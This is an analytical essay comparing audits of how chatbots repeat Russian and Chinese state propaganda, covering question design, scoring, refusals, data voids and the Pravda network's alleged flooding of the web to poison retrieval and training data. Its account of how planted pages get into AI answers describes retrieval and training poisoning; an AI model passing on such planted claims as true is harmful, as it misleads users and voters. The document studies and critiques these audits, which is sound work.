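A model that has memorised a propaganda article may still identify the story as false when users ask about it. Auditors check what users see by asking deployed chatbots about false claims already in circulation and counting the answers that repeat them. NewsGuard has published such audits since 2024, and one of them is the source of the common statement that chatbots repeat Russian propaganda a third of the time.

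### How auditors word the questions and score the answers

NewsGuard picks a claim that it has already debunked and usually asks chatbots about it in three ways. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. A neutral question would be whether Ukraine bombed the monastery, while a leading question would assume that it did and ask why. In the third kind, NewsGuard poses as a propagandist and might request a post repeating the false story that American officials did not attend an expensive banquet given by Taiwan's foreign minister.

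Some critics object that leading and malicious questions provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard replies in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that real users often arrive with assumptions, and that some do want to produce propaganda. That is true, but someone who requests a false article already knows what it will contain, so a chatbot that writes it helps a propagandist without misleading the person who asked. A rate that pools all three kinds of question therefore doesn't measure how often a chatbot misleads its users.

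Auditors usually sort the answers into those that repeat the claim, those that decline to answer and those that debunk it, but many answers don't fit neatly into one category. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a joint project with NewsGuard, researchers asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in French hospitals had stayed in the country illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video imitating the magazine. A caveat that Meta AI could find no official confirmation appeared in the sixth paragraph of the answer.

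NPR checked whether each answer opened with an accurate reply or a challenge to the false premise, accurately analysed the claim or its sources at any point, and reached the right conclusion. It classed an answer that did all three as a debunk and one that did none as a complete failure. It called anything in between "muddled" and counted that as a failure too.

Such choices can change a published rate by several percentage points. In NewsGuard's first audit, in July 2024, 152 of 570 answers repeated a Russian claim outright and another 29 repeated it with a disclaimer, according to figures quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. NewsGuard's rate of 31.75% includes both groups, and would have been 26.7% without the answers that carried a disclaimer.

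### Refusals and the rising error rate

The "third of the time" figure comes from a March 2025 audit in which NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 claims from the Pravda network. AIN's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and other chatbots spread Russian propaganda* (2025) lists them as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok, Perplexity and three less popular ones. NewsGuard worded each claim three ways, which produced 450 answers. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.5% of the answers and debunked it in 48.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. In the other 18.2%, they gave no clear answer.

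In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) presented this as proof that the network was shaping chatbots' answers. But the test measured only how often chatbots repeated claims the network had published, and the network copies all its content from other sources.

Five months later, NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported a rate of 35%, up from 18% in August 2024. The table combines the four audits. For the two August audits, the debunked share is the remainder after subtracting the other two shares.

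| Audit | Claims | Repeated | Declined or unclear | Debunked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 19 from John Mark Dougan's fake news sites | 32% | 25% | 43% |
| August 2024 | False claims in the news | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| March 2025 | 15 from the Pravda network | 34% | 18% | 48% |
| August 2025 | False claims in the news | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The share of false answers nearly doubled between the two Augusts, but the share of debunks also rose, because the chatbots had stopped refusing to answer. NewsGuard attributes this to web search. Chatbots that used to respond that their training data ended too early now search the web, and sometimes they find a propaganda site. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the error rate rose from about 26% to 35%, much less than a doubling.

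Even that change may partly reflect the choice of claims. The rate fell from 32% in July 2024 to 18% a month later, and the chatbots can hardly have improved that much so quickly. Using a different set of claims seems to have changed the rate nearly as much as a year of changes to the chatbots did.

Refusals also explain most of a more recent gap between Chinese and Western chatbots. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reported that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. According to Mediaweek's *Study* (2026), the Chinese chatbots declined to answer 24% of the time and the Western ones 0.5%. If the chatbots repeated the claims in all the remaining failures, the Chinese ones did so about 29% of the time and the Western ones about 23.5%.

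Some of those repetitions could do harm. For example, DeepSeek falsely said that China had blockaded four major Taiwanese ports during a military exercise in December 2025, which might have alarmed a company that ships goods through them. The refusals leave users without a correction, as Beijing would want, but they may come from the developers' choices rather than from polluted sources.

### Subjects that few reliable sources cover

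A month earlier, Lin and Blachez (2026) asked 11 chatbots about ten pro-China claims in English and Mandarin for *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*. In the main result, which excludes malicious questions, the chatbots repeated the claims in 24% of English answers and 33% of Mandarin ones. For example, Mistral's chatbot answered in English that there was no credible evidence that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. In Mandarin, it answered that they had, and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

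Lin and Blachez attribute the gap to the influence of Chinese state media on Mandarin websites. The chatbots' citations give this some support. The chatbots cited Chinese-language pages from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, nine times in their Mandarin answers and cited no Sputnik pages in their English ones. Stock propaganda phrases, such as "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China", appeared in 18% of Mandarin answers and 7% of English ones.

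However, the subject of the claim mattered more than the language. Half of the claims were about Taiwan and half were aimed at the West.

| Claims about | Repeated in English | Repeated in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| The West | 15% | 25% |
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |

Someone asking about Taiwan in English was more likely to get a false answer than someone asking about the West in Mandarin. Lin and Blachez suggest that foreign media report little local news from Taiwan, so most of what chatbots find comes from Chinese state media. This explains the English result better than the Mandarin one, because Taiwan's free press publishes in Mandarin. With only five claims on each subject, one or two unusually successful stories could also account for much of the difference.

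For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index, a British non-profit, deliberately chose topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly mention. It collected 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large to questions about false or contested claims on these topics. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

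In those two figures, "repeated" includes answers that named the source and warned the user, so the models look equally bad even though their answers differed. For example, when asked whether Russia had taken Volnoye, a village in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region, Mistral said yes and cited the Russian Ministry of Defence without any caveat. Claude also passed on the ministry's claim, but added that every report it had found came from Russian state media and that it could find no independent confirmation.

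The Index also reported what the models did with the claims they repeated. Its figures, recalculated as shares of all 128 answers, are roughly as follows.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Did not repeat the claim | 30% | 29% |
| Repeated it with a warning or contradiction | 42% | 14% |
| Repeated it and named the source, without judging it | 8% | 23% |
| Presented it as true | 20% | 34% |

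By this measure, about one in five of Claude's answers and one in three of Mistral's misled users. Of the answers that repeated a claim, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true.

The Index says that the capture of Volnoye never happened, but its auditors face the same shortage of reliable reports as the chatbots. It calls the claims as a group "contested or false". When nobody independent has reported on a village, an answer like Claude's may be the best honest answer a chatbot can give, and scoring it as a failure would reward a confident guess.

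### Whether the false answer came from a search

In *GEO for Geopolitics*, published in July 2026 by the British think tank Demos, Miller, Perry and Devine argue that hostile states are already manipulating what AI systems retrieve. For their case study, they took 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, the fake human rights group that Yevgeny Prigozhin set up, and asked five models about them in English, German and French. Many of the claims were grotesque, including one that Ukraine was using the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products.

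Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, reports that 16.6% of about 3,000 answers served the foundation's purpose, either by endorsing a claim or by treating it as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without telling the user that the foundation was under sanctions or illegitimate. A further 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way, according to Nilsson-Julien (2026) in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. The first two groups make up nearly half of the answers, but those in the second may not be failures, because an answer can omit the sanctions without stating anything false.

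Both models tested were small, and larger ones might have done better. Neither was the version most people use. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that its model, GPT-4.1 Mini, had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT, and had since been retired. Mistral said Demos had tested its raw model, not its consumer product, which checks context before answering.

The evidence of deliberate targeting is weaker than the evidence that models repeated the claims. Miller reports that 98% of the foundation's pages allowed AI crawlers to extract unlimited text. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile blog post about the study, replies that a common WordPress plugin adds this setting by default and that Demos's own web page has it. If so, the setting is very weak evidence of the foundation's intent.

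The same post includes the objection that the models might have learned the claims in training. This is less convincing for answers that linked to the foundation's articles, such as GPT-4.1 Mini's answer about the meat products. But the model might have given the same answer without the article.

Turning off web search separates the two routes, training and retrieval, more cleanly. The Institute of the Estonian Language did this in June 2026, when it asked 60 models 75 questions about 14 Russian propaganda narratives. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that Claude models ranked highest and Mistral's were in the bottom third. According to *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026), Claude models took six of the top ten places. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5. Specialists from Propastop, an Estonian group that tracks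 propaganda, checked its scoring, but a model may still prefer answers that resemble its own.

Mistral's poor result is easier to trust because it recurs in tests with different methods. Its chatbot repeated 38% of the pro-China claims across both languages in NewsGuard's July 2026 audit, close to the worst score, and Mistral Large did worse than Claude on the Index's data voids. Mistral's models also did badly without web search, so the cause is probably partly their training or post-training and not only the pages they retrieve.

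Retrieved pages seem to affect Claude's answers as well. NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's answers when it failed to debunk a claim than when it succeeded. The sources may have misled Claude, or the claims may have been obscure ones, which have few other sources and are also harder to debunk.

Counting the links in a chatbot's answers can miss some of the pages it used. In the Global Disinformation Index's test, Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations. The Index therefore had to work out from the wording of the answers which sources Claude had relied on.

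### The same question, asked again

Mistral's confident answer about Volnoye was one of eight it gave to the same question. In another, it said there was no evidence that Russia had taken the village. In a third, it reported the ministry's claim and warned that Moscow sometimes exaggerates its gains. Another attributed the claim to the ministry without saying whether to believe it. The eight answers fell into all four of the Index's categories, so an auditor who asked only once could have recorded Mistral as anything from accurate to completely fooled.

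A chatbot's answers to the same question vary because language models normally generate each word partly at random, and a new search may also return different pages. A screenshot of one bad answer is therefore very weak evidence about a chatbot, and rankings based on small samples are unreliable.

In the comparison of English and Mandarin, each chatbot gave only 20 answers per language to neutral and leading questions. Lin and Blachez describe Meta AI's gap as the biggest, with false answers 10% of the time in English (two answers) and 25% in Mandarin (five answers). A chatbot with a true error rate of 25% would score between 10% and 40% in most samples of that size. The average for all 11 chatbots is less affected by chance because it uses 220 answers in each language, but those answers concern only ten claims.

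Repeating questions over time helps to separate chance errors from lasting weaknesses. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, then scored the answers to 22 of the questions. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports a handful of clear inconsistencies, including one case where a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. No model repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. The questions covered topics such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers, on which there are plenty of reliable pages.

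Answers to questions about breaking news should change more than these, because the sources change. NewsGuard asks about claims in the month when they are spreading, and warns that repeating an audit weeks later will probably give different results, partly because chatbots will by then cite new debunks. The user's location, language, subscription and earlier conversations can also affect an answer. A lower rate in a later test therefore doesn't prove that the first was wrong, but the first rate may have been accurate for only a few weeks.

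### Performance under attack and in ordinary use

These audits can show whether a chatbot fails on certain claims, which kinds of claim cause the most failures, and whether one model handles them better than another. They don't measure how often ordinary users get a false answer, because the auditors choose the questions and ask about claims they already know are false. If, hypothetically, one question in 10,000 concerned such a claim, a chatbot that failed a quarter of the time would give one such false answer for every 40,000 questions. A Google spokesperson similarly told NPR that its questions were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use.

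NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with ordinary search engines, which the earlier audits had not done. In July 2026 they asked six popular chatbots 30 neutral and leading questions about 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran. On average, the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. For the comparison, NPR counted a chatbot answer as a failure only if it didn't challenge the claim at all, and a search page only if every relevant link repeated the claim. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than search engines.

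The AI summaries above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the search links. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims. Those on Microsoft's Bing usually failed to debunk them, although they appeared for fewer than half of the questions. People who switch from search links to a chatbot may therefore see fewer unchallenged falsehoods, while people who read only the summary may see more. The comparison favored search engines because a page with nine false links and one accurate one counted as a success, even though a hurried reader might click on a false one.

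NewsGuard has a commercial interest in finding that chatbots fail, though this doesn't make its results wrong. It sells its ratings of news sites and access to the database of debunked claims it draws its questions from, and AI companies are potential customers for both. NPR's reporters scored the July 2026 answers themselves, but they relied on NewsGuard's claims and fact-checks.

Secrecy about the questions is a more serious problem. NewsGuard tested chatbots on 15 of the 207 false claims it says the Pravda network spread in 2024. Outsiders don't have the full list of questions, so they can't judge whether those 15 claims were typical or unusually likely to fool a chatbot. The company has given researchers newer claims and questions on request, which lets them run a similar test but not check the original one. According to flyingpenguin, NewsGuard declined to give the full list to reporters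 from the Swiss newspaper *NZZ*.

The one good reason to keep questions private before a test is that a company can fix its answers to the exact questions an auditor publishes but not to similar ones, which would inflate its next score. After NPR shared failed searches with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had already updated some of its own answers. NewsGuard could avoid this problem by publishing each list of claims after the audit and using new claims for the next one.

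## Tests on broader questions, and why the rates disagree

Other auditors have reported much lower rates of false answers than NewsGuard, or have counted links to state media instead. Their headline figures run from 5% to 57%. Much of this spread comes from which questions they chose and what they counted.

### A second test of the Pravda network's claims

In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's claims about a third of the time. About seven weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran a similar test and found a rate of 5%. They put 13 questions in English to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Manchester and Bern, in four separate sessions per chatbot in each city, which gave 416 answers.

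The team adapted five of the questions from NewsGuard's report. Five more were based on very specific stories on Pravda sites, which no one had debunked because the names or places in them were too obscure. The last three were about broad claims that reputable media had debunked many times.

Only 21 answers confirmed a false claim, and 14 of them came from Gemini. That was 13.5% of Gemini's answers, compared with about 2% for the other three chatbots combined. Thirty-four answers, or 8%, linked to a Pravda site, and nearly all of these came from Copilot. Four of the 34 used the link to support the false claim. Of the other 30, about two-thirds warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation, but a third presented the Pravda story as one side of "conflicting reports". Only one answer identified the Pravda site itself as a source of disinformation.

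The audit's 416 responses came from only 13 questions, asked on one day in one language. Repeating the questions added little new information, because ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok changed their verdict on a repeated question only 3% to 4% of the time, and Gemini 17%. Alyukov and colleagues call the audit preliminary and warn against generalising from it.

It still leaves a gap. Newer models can't explain it, because the two tests were only weeks apart. The choice of subject can't explain all of it either, because even if all 21 false answers had come from the five questions adapted from NewsGuard, the rate on those questions would have been 13%. The rest of the gap could come from which five questions the team adapted, from the six other chatbots that NewsGuard tested, or from scoring. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it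 as disinformation.

### Counting links to state media

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, looked at sources instead of false claims. Its study, *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), used three questions on each of five topics connected with the war in Ukraine: one neutral, one slanted, and one that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. In one of the demanding questions, a supposed journalist asked for sources about Ukrainian refugees plotting terrorist attacks. Four chatbots answered all 15 questions in five languages, which made 300 answers.

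Nearly 18% of the answers cited a source that ISD attributed to the Russian state. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for slanted ones and 24% for the demanding ones.

These rates count citations of ministries and state broadcasters as well as covert websites, regardless of how the source was used in the answer. Someone who asks about the main obstacles to peace needs to know what Moscow wants, and the Russian foreign ministry is a reasonable source for that. This may partly explain why questions about peace talks produced twice as many of these citations as questions about refugees. Other citations are harder to defend. When asked in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, ChatGPT cited an article by the Russian broadcaster RT that an Azerbaijani website had republished. The European Union has sanctioned RT, but a filter that blocks only RT's own addresses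 would miss this copy.

The highest figure of this kind, 57%, comes from *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. In October and November 2025, researchers put about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and counted the answers that cited at least one "state-aligned" outlet.

Al Jazeera alone appeared 52% of the time. FDD classes it as propaganda because Qatar's government provides most of its money, members of the ruling family run it, and Qatar has no free press. Researchers who treated it as a news organisation with a bias on some subjects would probably get a much lower rate from the same answers. FDD's figure for Russian sources is closer to those of the other audits. The Pravda network and the news agency TASS appeared for 20% of the neutral questions about Ukraine, though there were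 only about 20 such questions.

Every question also ended with the instruction "Cite your sources", which probably raised the rate, because an answer with more links is more likely to include one to a state-aligned outlet. If each link independently had a 10% chance of leading to such an outlet, an answer with eight links would have a 57% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9⁸).

FDD attributes the citations mainly to differences in access, rather than to planting. State outlets publish a great deal that is free to read, while many Western newspapers charge readers or block AI crawlers. FDD cites a study by the public relations firm BuzzStream in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their pages. Publishers' decisions about payment may therefore be raising the share of state media in AI answers.

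### Latvia's election in three languages

The largest study of citations concerns the 2026 parliamentary election in Latvia, a country that Russia has tried to influence for years. NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga, collected 18,263 answers around the election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI summaries. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) reports how many of the answers cited sources that a hostile state owned or influenced.

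| Language of the question | Answers citing a hostile-state source |
|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% |
| English | 9.8% |
| Latvian | 4.0% |

A voter who asked in Russian was almost nine times as likely to get such a source as one who asked in Latvian. The answers were mostly factual but rarely included a note that a source belonged to a state.

Little of this looks like an operation aimed at the election. The share of answers citing hostile-state sources did not rise before the vote. Most citations to those sources were to Russian state media and institutions publishing under their own names, and 1% were to the Pravda network. If answers citing hostile-state sources typically did so once or twice, only about one in 150 to 300 Russian-language answers cited a Pravda site.

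The team also looked at Sweden's 2026 election, where 20.9% of Russian-language answers cited hostile-state sources. Few Swedish voters ask about politics in Russian, so nobody would have much reason to plant Russian text for them. The Swedish figure is therefore a rough guide to how often these systems cite such sources in Russian without targeted planting. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the higher Latvian figure to the country's Russian-language media, which reflect Moscow's long effort to influence Russian speakers abroad. That effort was also deliberate, but it was aimed at people and began long before chatbots. The flat trend rules out a late surge in citations, but it doesn't rule out an effect that had already built up over the years.

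### Nearly 90,000 answers about Ukraine

All these audits depend on somebody's choice of questions. Two Princeton researchers, Greene and Shapiro (2026), tried to remove that choice by having software write the questions. In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2026, they generated 6,000 questions from samples of documented Kremlin propaganda and of ordinary news about Ukraine. They put the questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers, about three per question from each model.

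It measured whether an answer repeated the arguments of a Kremlin narrative, whether it gave the Kremlin's view of events without correcting it, and whether it cited a known propaganda outlet. Under 10% of answers to questions drawn from propaganda aligned with the Kremlin's narratives, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's view also questioned it.

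This is the best available evidence that the alarming rates don't describe ordinary use. Its weak point is the scoring, because there are too many answers (90,000) for people to read and software has to judge them as well. A narrative is also vaguer than a particular false claim. An answer could reject the theme that NATO started the war and still repeat an invented detail about a NATO base. The result is an average over thousands of questions, and the rate could be much higher on a few of them. A rate of 8% would still mean that about one answer in twelve favoured the Kremlin when someone asked about one of its themes.

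### Why the rates disagree

The table puts the main figures side by side, with what each audit counted.

| Audit | Subject of the questions | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Disinformation Index | Claims in data voids | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70–71% |
| FDD | Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan | Citing any state-aligned outlet | 57% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, in Russian | Latvia's election | Citing any hostile-state source | 34.6% |
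| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Claims on Pravda sites | Repeating the claim | 34% |
| Maristany de las Casas | The war in Ukraine | Citing any Russian state source | 18% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin narratives | Aligning with the narrative | Under 10% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Kremlin claims | Confirming the claim | 5% |

The choice of questions probably matters most, because it changes the rate even within a single study. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, the five NewsGuard questions produced 14 of the 34 links to Pravda sites, and the five obscure questions produced the other 20. The three broad questions, asked of the same chatbots on the same day, produced none in 96 answers. Greene and Shapiro also found a higher rate for propaganda themes than for ordinary news.

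The language of the question can matter almost as much, but only for some languages. ISD found little difference among the five it tested. Russian state sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers in each of Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 in each of French and German. These are all languages of countries with a free press, and the Spanish and Italian answers mostly cited Russian sources written in English. The Latvian study included Russian, the language in which Russian state outlets publish most of their work. NewsGuard found a smaller gap of the same kind between Mandarin and English.

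A language gap can arise without propaganda, because a model may understand or search less well in one language than in another. Greene and Shapiro, with partners at the University of Pennsylvania, tested chatbots on practical questions about voting in the 2026 American election, and every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish. Training can also add a slant in some languages, as Waight and colleagues showed for state-controlled text.

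Retrieval differs between chatbots. According to FDD, Claude searches with Brave, while Gemini uses Google's index. When FDD's researchers asked for the latest casualty figures in the war in Ukraine, Claude cited the Pravda network, though a Google search for the same words returned no Pravda page in its first 100 results. An audit of one chatbot may therefore be a poor guide to another that uses a different index.

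The date of a test explains only part of the disagreement. NewsGuard found that chatbots declined to answer far more often in 2024, so the date matters when comparing later tests with tests from that year. Chatbots may also have become more consistent. Alyukov and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which up to 53% of a chatbot's answers on disinformation about the war differed from its earlier answers. They found far less variation themselves, although their questions were also different. But changes in the models can't explain the gaps between tests from the same season. Two audits in the spring of 2025 produced rates of 34% and 5%, and two others in the autumn of 2026 produced rates of about 70% and under 10%.

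The remaining difference is between citing a source, repeating its claim and endorsing the claim. A chatbot can do any of these without the others. The Global Disinformation Index found that Claude read more high-risk Russian sites than Mistral but presented fewer of the contested claims as true. In one of FDD's tests, ChatGPT answered that Israel controlled more than half of Gaza, and linked to articles with headline figures of 70% and 81% without adopting those figures. FDD treats this as a factual conflict, although the headlines refer to no-go zones and areas under displacement orders, a broader measure than control.

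The chatbots' rankings change accordingly. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), Greene and Shapiro report that Gemini does not cite Kremlin domains, that Claude almost always corrects the Kremlin's view, and that ChatGPT rarely aligns with it. Each company could use these findings to claim that its chatbot is the safest. Counting links also makes a chatbot look safer if it hides its sources. ISD praised Gemini for its warnings and for showing few state sources, but noted that it did not always link to the sources it mentioned.

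Endorsement is the most relevant measure of whether chatbots mislead people. Citations also matter, because they send readers to the outlet and lend it credibility. Someone who clicks a link to check an answer may find an article far more slanted than the answer.

### One chatbot, several failure rates

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the choice of questions can change a rate. Suppose a chatbot gives false answers to 70% of the questions that fall into data voids and to 2% of all other questions. Suppose also that people ask it 100,000 questions about politics, and that 1% of them fall into voids.

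The chatbot gives 700 false answers to the 1,000 void questions and 1,980 to the other 99,000. That makes 2,680 false answers, an overall rate of 2.7%. An auditor who writes a different mix of questions will get a different rate from the same chatbot.

| Share of questions in data voids | False answers |
|---|---|
| 100% | 70% |
| 50% | 36% |
| 10% | 8.8% |
| 1% | 2.7% |

An auditor who takes half the questions from voids gets roughly NewsGuard's result, and one who takes a tenth of the questions from voids gets a result like Greene and Shapiro's. This doesn't prove that the mix of questions explains the published rates, because other assumptions would fit them too. But reported rates of 70% and 3% could both be accurate for the same chatbot.

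The low overall rate can also mislead because a campaign to influence one vote needs only a week in which false answers are more common. When a fabricated story spreads, many people ask about it within a few days, before anyone has reported on it properly. If void questions rose from 1% to 5% of the total for a week, the overall rate would double to 5.4%, and almost two-thirds of the false answers would concern voids, up from about a quarter.

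The actual share of questions that fall into voids is unknown. Alyukov and colleagues think users seldom get disinformation under normal conditions, because they would have to ask something very specific about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards would also have to fail. This is plausible, but only the AI companies have the records to check it. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that the companies publish aggregated data on what people ask.

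### Flooding or data voids

The auditors also disagree about why chatbots use propaganda sites at all. NewsGuard's original account, as Axios reported it in March 2025, was that the Pravda network floods the web to influence chatbots rather than people. According to Riddle, an online journal about Russia, coordinated falsehoods would gradually lead models to treat a claim as true and widely corroborated. Others doubted that this was working, and a November 2025 commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) asked whether the public was in the middle of a moral panic.

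Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids instead. They argue that if flooding worked, links to Pravda sites would appear in answers to all kinds of questions, but the links appeared only for narrow questions, where a search finds little else. The researchers also doubt that the network deliberately targets such voids, because it republishes whatever pro-Kremlin sources put out, whether or not Western media cover the same subject.

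The argument counts against one version of the flooding claim, that volume dominates search results on every topic. It is weaker against two others. Counting links would not detect text that a model absorbed in training, because that text leaves no link. A network that copies everything also does not need to look for voids, because if it publishes millions of articles a year, it will have a page about most of the obscure subjects that Russian media mention, including many that no one else covers.

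Both explanations can be true, because a publisher can flood an existing void or create one by inventing a story. NewsGuard itself uses both. TechBriefly (2025) quotes NewsGuard's August 2025 audit as finding chatbots "stumbling into data voids where only the malign actors offer information". The Global Disinformation Index also describes voids as blind spots that adversaries can create as well as exploit.

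The clearest recent case of a void that someone created comes from the American midterm elections. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably made with AI falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt, a former American intelligence official, writes that the video had links to Russia and that AI products from Google and Microsoft repeated some of its false claims. Because the accusation was new, reliable coverage of it could hardly have existed beforehand, and the people behind the video did not need millions of articles to get its claims into AI answers.

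In a similar Chinese case, NewsGuard asked Copilot how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. Copilot cited AmigoNews, a site whose headline claimed eight million signatures. AmigoNews belongs to a network of 13 fake news sites that the Chinese government reportedly controls. Copilot had little independent reporting to draw on about a petition of that size.

Evidence from Latvia fits neither explanation. Hostile-state sources appeared most often there on well-documented topics, so a lack of coverage cannot be the main reason. The Pravda network hardly featured, so its flooding cannot be the reason either. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how AI assistants select their sources. In Russian, that selection seems to favour large state outlets even when other sources exist.

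Whether volume adds anything once a claim is already online is still in dispute. So far the audits support the sceptics. The Pravda network supplied 1% of hostile citations in Latvia, two links in the whole ISD study, and none in answers to the broad questions that Alyukov and colleagues asked. Laboratory experiments provide somewhat more evidence that volume matters, since several models accepted a claim more readily when it appeared under three outlets' names than under one. But those experiments tested volume only where no other pages contradicted the claim.

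Researchers could separate the explanations by measuring whether chatbots repeat a claim more often as copies of it multiply while the amount of reliable coverage stays the same. If flooding works, the rate should rise with the number of copies even on subjects that reputable outlets cover well. If voids in reliable coverage are the whole explanation, extra copies should make little difference on those subjects, and the rate on obscure ones should fall soon after reliable reports appear.

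None of these audits followed claims in this way, but it would not be hard to do. Researchers could pick a few hundred new claims from the network, count each claim's copies and independent reports every day, and ask chatbots the same questions throughout. Big stories attract more of both, so the researchers would have to compare claims with similar numbers of independent reports but different numbers of copies.

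Researchers need to test the effect of training separately, with web search turned off. Common Crawl began archiving far more of the network's English pages in late 2024. Researchers could take a model whose training data ended before that increase, and its successor, and test both on false claims that the network had spread and equally well-covered ones that it had not. If the successor did worse only on the network's claims, flooding would be the most likely cause.

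## Whether polluted answers change what people and institutions decide

Audits check only the chatbot's answer, but planted text doesn't affect a society unless people also read that answer, believe it and act on it. Researchers know a good deal about how well chatbots can persuade people when told to. They know much less about the effect of ordinary answers with a slight slant, and almost nothing about the effect of answers slanted by planted text.

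### How many people ask, and how many check

About half of American adults now use chatbots. In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report that 13% use them to get news. Six in ten read the AI summaries above search results, so a planted page that gets into them can reach many people who never use a chatbot.

In the countries covered by the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. The figure is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% of people call AI their main source of news. Use may be higher for elections, since about a fifth of American adults in autumn 2026 were using or planning to use AI to look up candidates or ballot questions.

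Few people turn to chatbots in the first hours of a story, when the fewest other reports are available to contradict a false claim. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* describes a 2025 Pew poll in which 1% of Americans said they went first to a chatbot for breaking news and 28% to a search engine. Google also turns off its AI summaries for some news searches, particularly about breaking stories, according to the Reuters Institute.

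Only 20% of people trust news from chatbots, but 44% of chatbot users do, probably because people who distrust chatbots avoid them. The people most likely to see a polluted answer are therefore also more inclined to believe it.

A chatbot's links to its sources help only the users who open them. In 27 countries, 4% of all respondents told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines. Only 9% of people in those countries use chatbots for news, so the 4% is a little under half of those users. The true share is probably lower, since people tend to overstate how carefully they check. A third of users also ask the chatbot whether a news source is reliable, and planted text could influence that answer too.

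In the experiment described in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who trusted the chatbot more were less likely to reach the right answer after it gave them a wrong one.

### Chatbots told to persuade

In December 2025, *Nature* and *Science* published two large studies of political persuasion by chatbots. For the *Nature* study, more than 2,300 Americans rated their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale in late summer 2024, then talked for about six minutes with a chatbot promoting one of them. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Harris supporters who talked with a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards him, and Trump supporters who talked with a pro-Harris chatbot moved about 2.3 points towards her. In similar tests with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, the shift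 was about ten points.

The conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, Vargiu and Nai note that the immediate effect was larger than that of the average political advert and that about a third of it remained a month later. But participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and a person reading a polluted answer usually has no such warning.

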